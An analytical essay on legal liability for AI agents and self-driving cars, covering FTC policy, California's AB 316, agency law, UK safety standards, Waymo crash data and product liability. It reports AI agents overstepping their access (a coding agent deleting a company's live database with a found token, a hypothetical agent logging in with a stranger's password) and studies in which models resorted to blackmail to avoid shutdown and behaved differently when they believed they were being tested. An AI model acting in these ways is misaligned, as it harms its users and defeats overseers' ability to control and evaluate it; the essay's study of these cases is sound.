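In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had not properly isolated hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Much of the coverage was about AI going rogue. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, objected to that language at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman.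 He said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" According to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association, he thinks such language helps companies avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Businesses that use agents also cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

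Ferguson also said that in past cases where an AI company blamed a runaway system, the company's audit trails showed the software following instructions. If that were always true, the fourth view would have few hard cases, because there would always be a human instruction to blame.

An agent doesn't always follow the rules its user sets. In April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent broke them. After running into a problem with its credentials, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups. The whole thing took about nine seconds.

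Brinsa, a consultant, thinks PocketOS still supports Ferguson's conclusion. The agent disobeyed its instructions, but it never went beyond the access it had. The token could delete live data, and the cloud platform didn't require a second confirmation. On this view, people are responsible for what an agent does because it always gets its access from them.

That works for PocketOS, whose own files contained the token. It works less well for the invoice agent, which found a stranger's password on a public website. The bookkeeper's firm could have, and perhaps should have, limited the agent to the credentials it was issued, but the firm never gave the agent the access it used to do the damage.

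Ferguson's position is also only an enforcement policy, as Brinsa points out, and no statute, regulation or court decision adopts it. Ferguson thinks this is not the time for new laws and wants to use the FTC's existing powers, perhaps including those over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. The agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models for safety.

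His record suggests how he would divide responsibility between a toolmaker and its customers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is responsible only when it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with it. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its own AI could do. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Under the reasoning in his Rytr dissent, the company selling the bookkeeping service would not be responsible unless it had reason to expect break-ins, and the bookkeeper's firm would bear most of the responsibility.

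Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, although it is unclear whether plaintiffs should sue the company that built the model or the business that used it.

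Treating the agent as a tool makes its act the bookkeeper's act, but it doesn't show that the bookkeeper had the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee in the fall. He agreed that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but he testified that the hacking laws, both civil and criminal, are badly suited to this kind of liability. Gabriel Weil warned in an interview with Bloomberg that if an agent did something that would be a crime if a human did it, current law might hold nobody liable.

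### Taking away the excuse

California legislators addressed Air Canada's argument in a statute. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defenses, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or pointing to someone else's share of the fault.

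So the statute removes an excuse without creating a duty. If the supplier sued in California, the bookkeeper's firm could not rely on the argument that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that no careful bookkeeper would have expected invoicing software to log in with a stolen password. But nobody expected this mainly because the agent acted autonomously. Judges will have to separate a forbidden argument from a permitted one that rests on the same facts, and that will take some years of cases. The statute also covers both developers and users, which leaves open how a court should divide damages between them.

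The answer is more complete for contracts. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Reed and colleagues describe it as making the user of an automated system responsible for the transactions the system makes, unless the other party knew or should have realized that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend.

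Suppose a shop's agent sells a $400 bicycle for $200. Bicycles sometimes go on sale at half price, so the buyer can probably keep it. If the agent sells the bicycle for 40 cents, the buyer should have realized something was wrong, and the shop can cancel the sale. The shop chose to trade through software and bears the ordinary risk of the software's mistakes, but customers can't exploit a mistake they could plainly see.

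This may be the best-drafted version of the fourth view. It works because a contract has two parties who dealt with each other, and the court only has to decide whether their deal stands. The same reasoning does not fit the invoice case, because the supplier there is not complaining about a deal.

### What agency law offers

Agency law is an older body of law that governs relationships in which one person, the principal, has another person, the agent, act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers, estate agents and company buyers all work under it. The law on AI agents can draw three main ideas from it.

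Authority covers the acts the principal has permitted. An instruction to collect invoices normally permits the obvious steps, such as logging in with the firm's own account or emailing the supplier about a rejected password. It wouldn't permit using the administrator's account. Loyalty requires the agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own or anyone else's, so a shopping agent shouldn't steer its user toward sellers who pay its developer a commission. Disclosure requires the agent to tell the principal what the principal would want to know. A human assistant who found the administrator's password should have told the bookkeeper before doing anything with it.

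In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) tests these ideas on a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any platform, how often it must report or ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt finds that agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents are very good at identifying such problems but less good at solving them. Principals usually control human agents by designing incentives, monitoring their work and enforcing the rules afterward. These methods might not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to support liability for what they do.

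Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, also reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, but for a different reason. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they say they think it is a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one. In law, an agent extends the principal's legal personality and must consent to the relationship, whereas in computer science an agent is an instrument. They worry that treating the instrument as a legal agent could lead to legal personhood for software, with rights and a liability shield, which is roughly what Air Canada asked for. So they use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineers for ways to do both.

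Much of Desai and Riedl's answer lies in application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. An airline's API accepts only certain requests in a certain form, whatever the program sending them is trying to do. Desai and Riedl argue that APIs already support more than a trillion dollars of American online retail a year and will limit agents as well. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal, since computer science has no developed account of conflicts of interest, and to have agents explain themselves so that users can prevent or reverse a bad step.

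The invoice agent shows the limit of relying on APIs. A portal that checks passwords will accept a correct one, no matter who found it or how. A capable agent looks for requests that pass an interface's checks.

Refusing to treat software as an agent also creates a problem for the fourth view, because it rules out the comparison with the clerk. If O'Keefe is right about vicarious liability, software without duties commits no wrong for a firm to answer for. That leaves the comparison with the brick, but Reed and colleagues note that a user's responsibility for a machine's failure depends on what the user could foresee and what precautions the user took. The firm's best defense is then one that AB 316 leaves open, that nobody expects invoicing software to break in, though every incident like the one at PocketOS weakens it.

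### Duties to get a result

Regulators have more experience with this problem than courts do, because they already supervise firms that hand regulated work to software. Reed and colleagues compared how four regulatory systems handle software that acts on its own: the EU AI Act and the rules for online platforms, data protection, and British financial services.

Data protection law and British financial regulation require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to prove it. An organization that lets an agent make those decisions has made one of them itself by choosing the agent, and Reed and colleagues see no basis on which it could deny responsibility for the result.

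Data protection authorities have acted on this view. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, and its attempts to recover the money did them serious and lasting damage. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument. The French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took action against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, holding it responsible for the more than three billion images of faces its software had collected. In March 2023 the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, which was including personal data in its answers without a legitimate basis.

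This is the best evidence that the fourth view works in practice, though it comes from simpler systems. A scoring program and an image scraper did what their operators set them up to do, and Clearview and OpenAI had built their own software. None of these authorities had to deal with a firm whose purchased agent did something the firm had forbidden.

British financial regulation also makes senior managers personally responsible for compliance in their own areas. The Financial Conduct Authority's earlier papers suggested that it would be unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defense. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance, left the question to future reform.

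Reed and colleagues trace how outcome duties that appear absolute as written become less strict in practice. The regulator publishes guidance on good practice, and its enforcement policy states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to put the failure right for the future. Most of the guidance concerns governance, which means assessing risks, installing safeguards, monitoring, and correcting what goes wrong. Even excellent governance only reduces a risk, so a regulator finds it hard to justify a heavy penalty for one failure at a well-run firm. Reed and colleagues call the resulting duty "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute. The platform rules require care and skill from the start, as do most of the AI Act's duties on firms using high-risk systems.

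The invoice agent also downloaded other customers' records, which probably contained personal data. That could formally put the bookkeeper's firm in breach, whatever it had intended, but a regulator would probably ask whether the firm had assessed the risk, what it had allowed the agent to access, and how soon it noticed the download. A firm with good answers might only have to delete the records and tighten its controls. That seems fair to the firm, but it is very different from treating the agent's act as the firm's own.

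### Responsibility without knowledge or control

Reed and colleagues doubt that even this softened duty will work, because regulators assume that a firm can predict the risks of its work, control them, and explain its failures. A firm using an agent may be able to do little of this. Confidentiality keeps developers and deployers from passing on everything they know about the model, and the firm can't rely on the agent's own explanations. Holding such a firm responsible can still make it choose its software more carefully, but only if it can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

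Leaving the duties with the firm can also reward ignorance. A firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence of problems and has to act on them, while a firm that barely looks can say it didn't know. The evidence can also expose a firm to other regulators. If a bank finds bias while monitoring a system for its financial regulator, the same finding could show breaches of data protection law and the AI Act. Ferguson's reliance on audit trails makes the problem worse unless regulators treat a missing log as a failure in its own right. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they effectively will, and that to survive an FTC investigation, companies will need detailed records of who authorized a task and with what permissions.

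Some harms can't be attributed to any one user. Agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without communicating. If fifty investment firms run such agents that all sell at once, the market could fall even if every firm had done its due diligence.

To give the firm more control, Reed and colleagues propose technical limits on what the agent can decide, arguing that reviewing its decisions afterward is not enough. Regulators can also make firms demand more from their suppliers. British outsourcing rules require financial firms to obtain information, cooperation and access from the companies that run their computer systems, and those companies responded by offering special contract terms for the financial sector. That worked because banks are valuable customers backed by a regulator. A bookkeeping firm with five employees lacks that bargaining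 power and has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

The fourth view already applies to drivers at Level 2, who must supervise the car. Few people object, because someone who is watching the road can step on the brake. Once the system drives alone, the view fits badly. The commuter on the British ring road did about as much as the bookkeeper, choosing the car and switching the system on. Yet British law relieves the commuter of the duty to stop at the red light, which the fourth view would leave with the user. The law can do this because a company takes legal responsibility for the car instead. Before legislators could excuse the bookkeeper's firm in the same way, they would have to find a company willing to take responsibility for the agent.

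## Whether good conduct can be written down and tested in advance

Before a company takes legal responsibility for a machine, and before a regulator accepts the company in that role, someone has to judge how the machine will behave. Supporters of design standards think a duty to behave well can be turned into a test that the machine passes before anyone uses it. Supporters of conduct rules doubt this, because courts work out much of what "reasonable" means from cases that nobody foresaw. Britain is now trying to write such a test for self-driving cars.

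### The careful and competent driver

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles, which ministers must take into account when they decide whether a car can drive itself safely. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of the UK Parliament approve it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets the statement's two aims, which are that authorized cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

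Which human driver to compare self-driving cars with had been an open question for years. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered three standards. A self-driving car could be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The last is the easiest to meet. Everyone who replied to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the commissions left the choice to the minister.

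An earlier government then proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. In its consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it. Several wanted a higher standard, others doubted that the cars could meet this one, and many asked what the phrase meant.

The Department has kept the "careful and competent" driver standard. It reasons that such a driver is already better than the average one. The new UN regulation uses almost the same phrase, so a stricter British rule would put extra requirements on developers and delay the cars. Industry also argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, but this objection is weak because nobody had defined careful and competent driving either. The Department asked the public and the industry what the phrase meant, and no clear definition emerged. In six workshops it commissioned, people gave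 the phrase moderate support but often found it ambiguous. They described good driving by what drivers do and seldom by crash statistics.

So the Department wrote the standard as a list of behaviors. It sorted the replies into five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. The draft's ten principles came from these themes, with a few additions that apply only to machines, such as staying within the limits of their design. Under another principle, anyone comparing a car with human drivers should use data on British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

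The agency that runs Britain's driving test has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. Officials will use it first on applications for commercial pilots, and the Department expects it to help with full authorization later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. The Dutch authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

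A British examiner can pass a learner after about forty minutes on the road because examiners know a great deal about people. A learner who stops at six red lights has understood them and will almost certainly stop at the seventh. A self-driving car might stop at six and still miss the seventh because the sun was low. An examiner can still fail a bad car quickly, but a pass is much weaker evidence about a car than about a person, so the Department also expects evidence from simulators and test tracks.

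The Department considered setting a numerical target as well, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against this because pilots will be too small to produce enough data, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and crash counts are available only after the minister has made the decision. Ministers will check results each year once the cars are in use.

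### One infraction every 100,000 miles

Under the UK Act, an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law is enough for authorization, but a single infraction afterward is a ground for suspension.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 1,000 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, and that they commit one infraction per 100,000 miles on average. Each car breaks a traffic rule about once every two and a half years, a record few human drivers could match. But the fleet drives 40 million miles and commits 400 infractions a year, more than one a day. Even if the minister accepted that rate as low, each infraction would still be a new ground for suspension.

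The two provisions are compatible only because the minister may suspend an authorization but doesn't have to. The UK Parliament also allowed a company to appeal on the ground that the infraction never happened or that the decision was unreasonable. A tribunal would probably find it unreasonable to take 1,000 cars off the road because one strayed into a bus lane. But neither the Act nor the draft statement contains a number the company could use to judge whether 400 is good. The Act requires ministers to consult the statement when judging whether a car drives safely, but not whether it drives legally.

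The yearly total is more useful as a check on the company's claims. If infractions happen independently at the claimed rate, the expected total is 400 and the standard deviation is its square root, 20, so the actual total will usually be within about 40 of 400. A total of 500 would be strong evidence that the cars drive worse than the company said. Infractions are common enough for this check to work within a year, but deaths are far rarer.

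### How many miles without a death

Suppose that people die in crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, and that the crashes are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−rn). A company that has driven *n* miles without a death can rule out a rate of *r* or worse, with 95 percent confidence, once that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

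Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that test cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

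According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the human rate has stayed around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so the requirement is still between 215 and 275 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi firm that began as Google's self-driving project, has now driven that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But it did so by running a taxi service over several years and many versions of its software. A test that takes years on public roads can't be done in advance, and a strict regulator would restart the count with every version.

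The national rate is also a poor guide to city streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's first four cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles the study covered, but a fleet as dangerous as the local human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo thinks it hasn't yet driven enough to compare deaths.

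### What Waymo's crash record shows

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare, and the largest comparison is Waymo's own. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars were in 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been, about 3 instead of 58. They were in 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury, roughly 183 instead of 1,024. Waymo counts every such crash in which its cars hit something or were hit, whoever was at fault. Its human benchmark uses police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injury crashes that people never report.

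The method comes from the company's peer-reviewed research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The Department for Transport cites the company's results from those miles, including 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, as a reason to expect safer roads, but adds that one operator's results may not hold for others.

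Teoh and two colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, so their result matters more than another study by Waymo would. They started from the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Because companies had to report even scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, they read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes.

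Some of the more detailed results rest on equally little data. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle only twice. Their crash rate with cyclists was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the margin of error is so wide that the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one.

The study isn't fully independent either, because Waymo volunteers the mileage and the companies write the crash narratives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, ran into a problem with these narratives while using a language model to classify them for every operator. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way, apparently because it followed the operator's account. Jang therefore relied on the contact data and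 found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one.

Many robotaxis are also empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between how often automated and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo responds, convincingly for its own fleet, that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by a similar amount, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

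Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the human drivers around them. They don't establish that the cars meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because the comparison is with average drivers, including drunk ones. Teoh and colleagues also distinguish between how humans actually drive and how well a human could drive. Comparing the cars with careful and competent drivers would require knowing how many miles such people drive, and nobody records that.

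Waymo has a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but it mostly uses the model to judge how well its software avoids collisions, since no mileage data exist for such drivers. The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Of all this evidence, the Chandler work comes closest to a test of conduct before use, although Waymo, which sells the rides, ran the test itself.

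Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. A British minister who has to report on every fleet each year would need better data.

### Rules that good drivers break

*When Engineering Meets Economics*, by Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, sorts driving tasks by whether an engineer can specify the right behavior in advance and whether anyone can measure the result, two ideas from the economics of managing employees. Stopping at a stop sign is easy to specify. Merging into traffic is hard to specify, but it is easy to see whether it went well. They would control stopping by rules and merging by results, and they accept that many tasks need both. A car or a person can have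 an excellent crash record and still break traffic law. They also mention the case of a car that avoids a crash by breaking a traffic law, after which somebody has to justify what it did.

Suppose the commuter's car is first in line at a red light on a narrow street, and an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. Many considerate drivers would edge over the line to let it through, which is an offense in Britain. The draft's eighth principle is that cars should interact safely with emergency services, and its first is that they should obey traffic law. The draft doesn't rank them, so it doesn't settle whether the car should commit an infraction by edging forward or wait, which might delay the patient by a minute.

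Human drivers who cross the line for an ambulance mostly get away with it, because few police officers would bother with the case. A company can't count on the same leniency, because if its cars cross the line, its engineers probably decided they should, and a regulator can read that decision.

Legislators could write the exceptions down. The Highway Code already contains some, such as permission to cross solid double white lines, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or a cyclist doing 10 miles an hour or less. A tester can check whether a car follows that rule, because the car can measure the cyclist's speed. But the exception people use is broader, something like "when any sensible driver would", and only a person with judgment can decide whether a car has followed it. The drafters have in effect accepted this, because their principles include driving that is "contextually appropriate"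 and "considerate" around pedestrians, terms that an examiner or a jury would have to interpret. The British test is therefore partly a conduct rule that officials apply in advance.

### A driving test for an AI agent

An examiner testing the invoice agent would also need a person to compare it with, most obviously a careful and competent bookkeeper. Some of the British themes carry over fairly well. Noticing that a password belongs to somebody else resembles hazard perception, and asking the supplier for access corresponds to interacting with other road users. The examiner could build imitation portals, make some reject the agent's login, leave an administrator's password where the agent would find it, and count how often the agent used it.

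Such a test would take far less time than driving. By the same 3/r rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent breaks in on fewer than one job in 10,000 takes about 30,000 jobs in a row without a break-in. A developer could run that many in simulation without putting anyone at risk. But as with a fleet of cars, a low rate adds up. If a service handled a million jobs a day at that rate, its agents would commit 100 break-ins a day. Showing that they would commit fewer than one a day would take 3 million jobs without a break-in, which is a lot of computing but not twelve and a half years of driving.

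Agents tested in 2025 broke constraints at rates thousands of times too high for the bookkeeping service. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents running on 12 models. Each of the 40 multi-step tasks had a performance target that put the agent under pressure to break an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each task the instructions demanded the result, and in the other only the target pushed the agent toward it. The models broke the constraints in between 1.3 and 71.4 percent of cases, and nine of the twelve fell between 30 and 50 percent. These aren't rates of lawbreaking, because not every constraint was a law, and developers have released newer models since.

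*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested something closer to a crime. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a simulated company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure can't estimate how often an agent would attempt blackmail in ordinary work. The experiment does show that a model could identify an act as wrong and still do it, which a test of legal knowledge would miss.

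The same researchers found a bigger problem for testing. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that it was, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. The 3/r rule assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would at work. If it doesn't, 3 million clean test jobs show only how it behaves in tests. An agent can behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, whereas a car won't drive more carefully for an examiner unless an engineer has programmed it to, a kind of cheating that the Law Commissions wanted to make a crime.

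Testers can make the imitation portals more realistic, or run an agent on copies of real past jobs, much as Waymo did with the crashes in Chandler. This would narrow the gap but not close it, because the tester can't know which clue revealed the test to the agent. The tester should also count how often the agent refuses or stops to ask when nothing is wrong, since an agent that does no bookkeeping could otherwise get a perfect legal score.

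As with cars, the better evidence would come after release. A regulator would need to know how many jobs the agent did and of what kind, the equivalent of Waymo's mileage, and how many times it broke the law. Violations would be harder to count than jobs, because a break-in with a stolen password looks like an ordinary login.

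## What an injured person must prove, and who pays

Even a fleet with a safety record as good as Waymo's injures people, and they have bills to pay whoever was at fault. They need to know whom to claim against and whether proving the claim will cost more than it is worth.

Suppose a driverless taxi rolls through a red light at ten miles an hour and knocks a cyclist down. The cyclist cracks a wrist and misses two weeks of work. Treatment costs $7,000, lost pay comes to $3,500 and a new bicycle costs $1,500, for a total of $12,000.

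### Showing that a careful driver would have stopped

If a person had been driving, the cyclist would only have to show that a careful driver would have stopped. A witness or a video would probably be enough, since running a red light without an excuse counts as carelessness in American law. The driver's insurer would usually pay without a lawsuit. Under Widen and Koopman's computer driver proposal, the claim against the taxi's maker would work the same way.

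An injured cyclist may not need a new statute to bring a claim. Greenberg Traurig notes that no comprehensive federal law covers liability for self-driving cars, so state law and ordinary tort theories apply. Plaintiffs' lawyers are already using those theories against the companies. Advocate Magazine's *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* advises them to plead several at once, and says that in a negligence claim the system's behavior takes the place of a driver's judgment. When a motorcyclist sued GM in 2018 over one of its self-driving test cars, GM accepted in its answer that the car had to drive with reasonable care.

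A defendant could argue that software cannot be careless, and a judge might agree. In 2026, Missouri legislators considered bills that would make someone liable for both product defects and negligent operation of an automated vehicle. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) called this premature and unnecessary for safety. That position is reasonable if courts keep letting people sue companies for their vehicles' negligent driving. If courts stop, an injured cyclist would have to prove that the vehicle was defective.

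### Two tests for a defective design

The taxi left the factory as its maker intended, so the cyclist would have to attack the design. American states use two main tests.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. This test helps the cyclist, because taxi passengers expect a taxi to stop at red lights, and the cyclist doesn't need an engineer to explain why it didn't. But some courts have refused to apply the test to complex technology that ordinary consumers don't understand, and most states now rely on the other test.

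One test for a design defect asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. If a brake hose splits, an engineer can propose a thicker one. The taxi's software learned much of its behavior from examples, and there may be no single line of code that made it miss the light. The cyclist's expert might have to argue that the maker should have trained the software on more sunsets or added another sensor. The expert would then have to show that the changed car would have stopped, which could require rerunning the software with the maker's own tools and data.

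Peck, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, predicts that courts will soon abandon the alternative-design test for such products because it makes no sense to expect an injured person to examine and improve millions of lines of code. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts adopted strict product liability to help people who couldn't prove that a manufacturer had been careless, but have since moved back toward negligence for designs and warnings. The alternative-design test brings back some of that burden, because an injured person who must show what the maker reasonably should have built is close to having to prove carelessness.

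Plaintiffs can use both tests without examining the software, though. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, the plaintiffs pointed out that other manufacturers had installed a system that let the brake override the throttle, and Toyota hadn't. The case settled for $1.5 billion. Plaintiff Magazine's *Strict-products-liability claims can help you hold more defendants responsible* describes how lawyers used the consumer expectations test against the maker of a GPS device. A truck had killed a cyclist on a street closed to trucks, and the driver told the police that he was following the device's directions. The lawyers concluded that the device had failed its intended users.

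### When proof costs more than the injury

Widen and Koopman would keep product liability available, but they favor negligence, the ordinary fault-based law, largely because they think it is cheaper and more efficient for "garden-variety accident situations" in which the car plainly drove badly. Nobody examines a human driver's brain to find out why the driver missed a red light, and they see no reason to require the equivalent for a computer.

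The sums below are illustrative. They assume that the cyclist's lawyer takes a third of whatever the cyclist wins, and that the cyclist then pays the cost of proof. A software expert who works 200 hours at $400 an hour costs $80,000.

| Route | What the cyclist shows | Cost of proof | What the cyclist keeps of $12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The car ran the light | $1,000 for records and a doctor's report | $7,000 |
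| Product liability, with the fault traced into the software | What was wrong with the design and what would have been better | $80,000 | Nothing, and a bill for $72,000 |
| Product liability, with the defect inferred from the crash | A sound car would not have run the light | $5,000 for a crash reconstruction | $3,000 |
| Insurer pays first | The car caused the injury | $500 for paperwork, with no lawyer | $11,500 |

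The cyclist gets something only when two-thirds of the claim is more than the cost of the experts, so the claim has to be more than one and a half times that cost. With an $80,000 expert, the claim has to be worth over $120,000. Few lawyers would take the case on those terms, and the maker, knowing this, would have little reason to offer to settle.

Product claims against carmakers are rare. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), report between 5,000 and 12,000 resolved car negligence claims a year since 2000, compared with fewer than 200 product claims a year, and more recently fewer than 50. Insurers settle most crashes before they become lawsuits. If every driverless crash had to go through product liability, courts would have to handle many more of these cases, or many people with small injuries would give up their claims.

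### How scholars of product liability answer

Marchant and Bazzi, a lawyer and a computer scientist at Arizona State University, don't think the cyclist would need the $80,000 expert, because they expect courts to presume that a self-driving car is defective if it breaks a traffic rule and causes a crash. Lawyers call this reasoning res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lets a jury infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one, and most jurors would think that of a crash caused by a self-driving car running a red light.

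The maker could still insist that the cyclist identify the exact fault, but Marchant and Bazzi think an expert could nearly always find, with hindsight, something that might have worked better. The maker could also argue that the event was unforeseeable, perhaps because the software mistook a green balloon behind the signal for a green light. Marchant and Bazzi expect a jury to answer that the company knew its car would meet unexpected situations and sold it anyway.

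Pointing to the fleet's overall safety helps the maker little more under product liability than under negligence. GM argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks, which were more dangerous in side impacts, were safer in rear-end crashes and overall, but judges and juries considered only the kind of crash in front of them. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* quotes a plaintiffs' lawyer who makes the same point about driverless trucks. He welcomes the fall in crashes but says it doesn't answer the jury's question.

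This reply only partly closes the gap Widen and Koopman describe. It depends on judges accepting the inference, and a company that expects hundreds of small claims has reason to contest the first few. It also works best when the car has broken a specific rule. If a car drives carelessly without breaking a specific law, there is no violation to support the inference, though a jury could still find negligence.

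In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Smith (2017) wrote that requiring people to show how and why a system performed poorly could put many claims out of reach, especially those for minor injuries. But he concluded that existing product liability law is probably compatible with automated driving. He expected the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, which he estimated to be large but not extraordinary. In his view, the move from negligence to product liability helps victims only if they can recover more of their losses.

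People with serious injuries could often collect more from a robotaxi company than from a human driver. Many American drivers carry only the small amount of insurance that their state requires, so someone with a $2 million injury may win against a careless driver and collect only a fraction of it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Waymo insures each vehicle for $5 million. A rich defendant matters most to someone with a severe injury, such as a broken spine, while the cost of proof is a bigger obstacle for someone with a cracked wrist. Passengers may have to settle their claims outside court, since Koopman warned Congress that companies push injury claims into private arbitration. A cyclist who never accepted the app's terms can still go to court.

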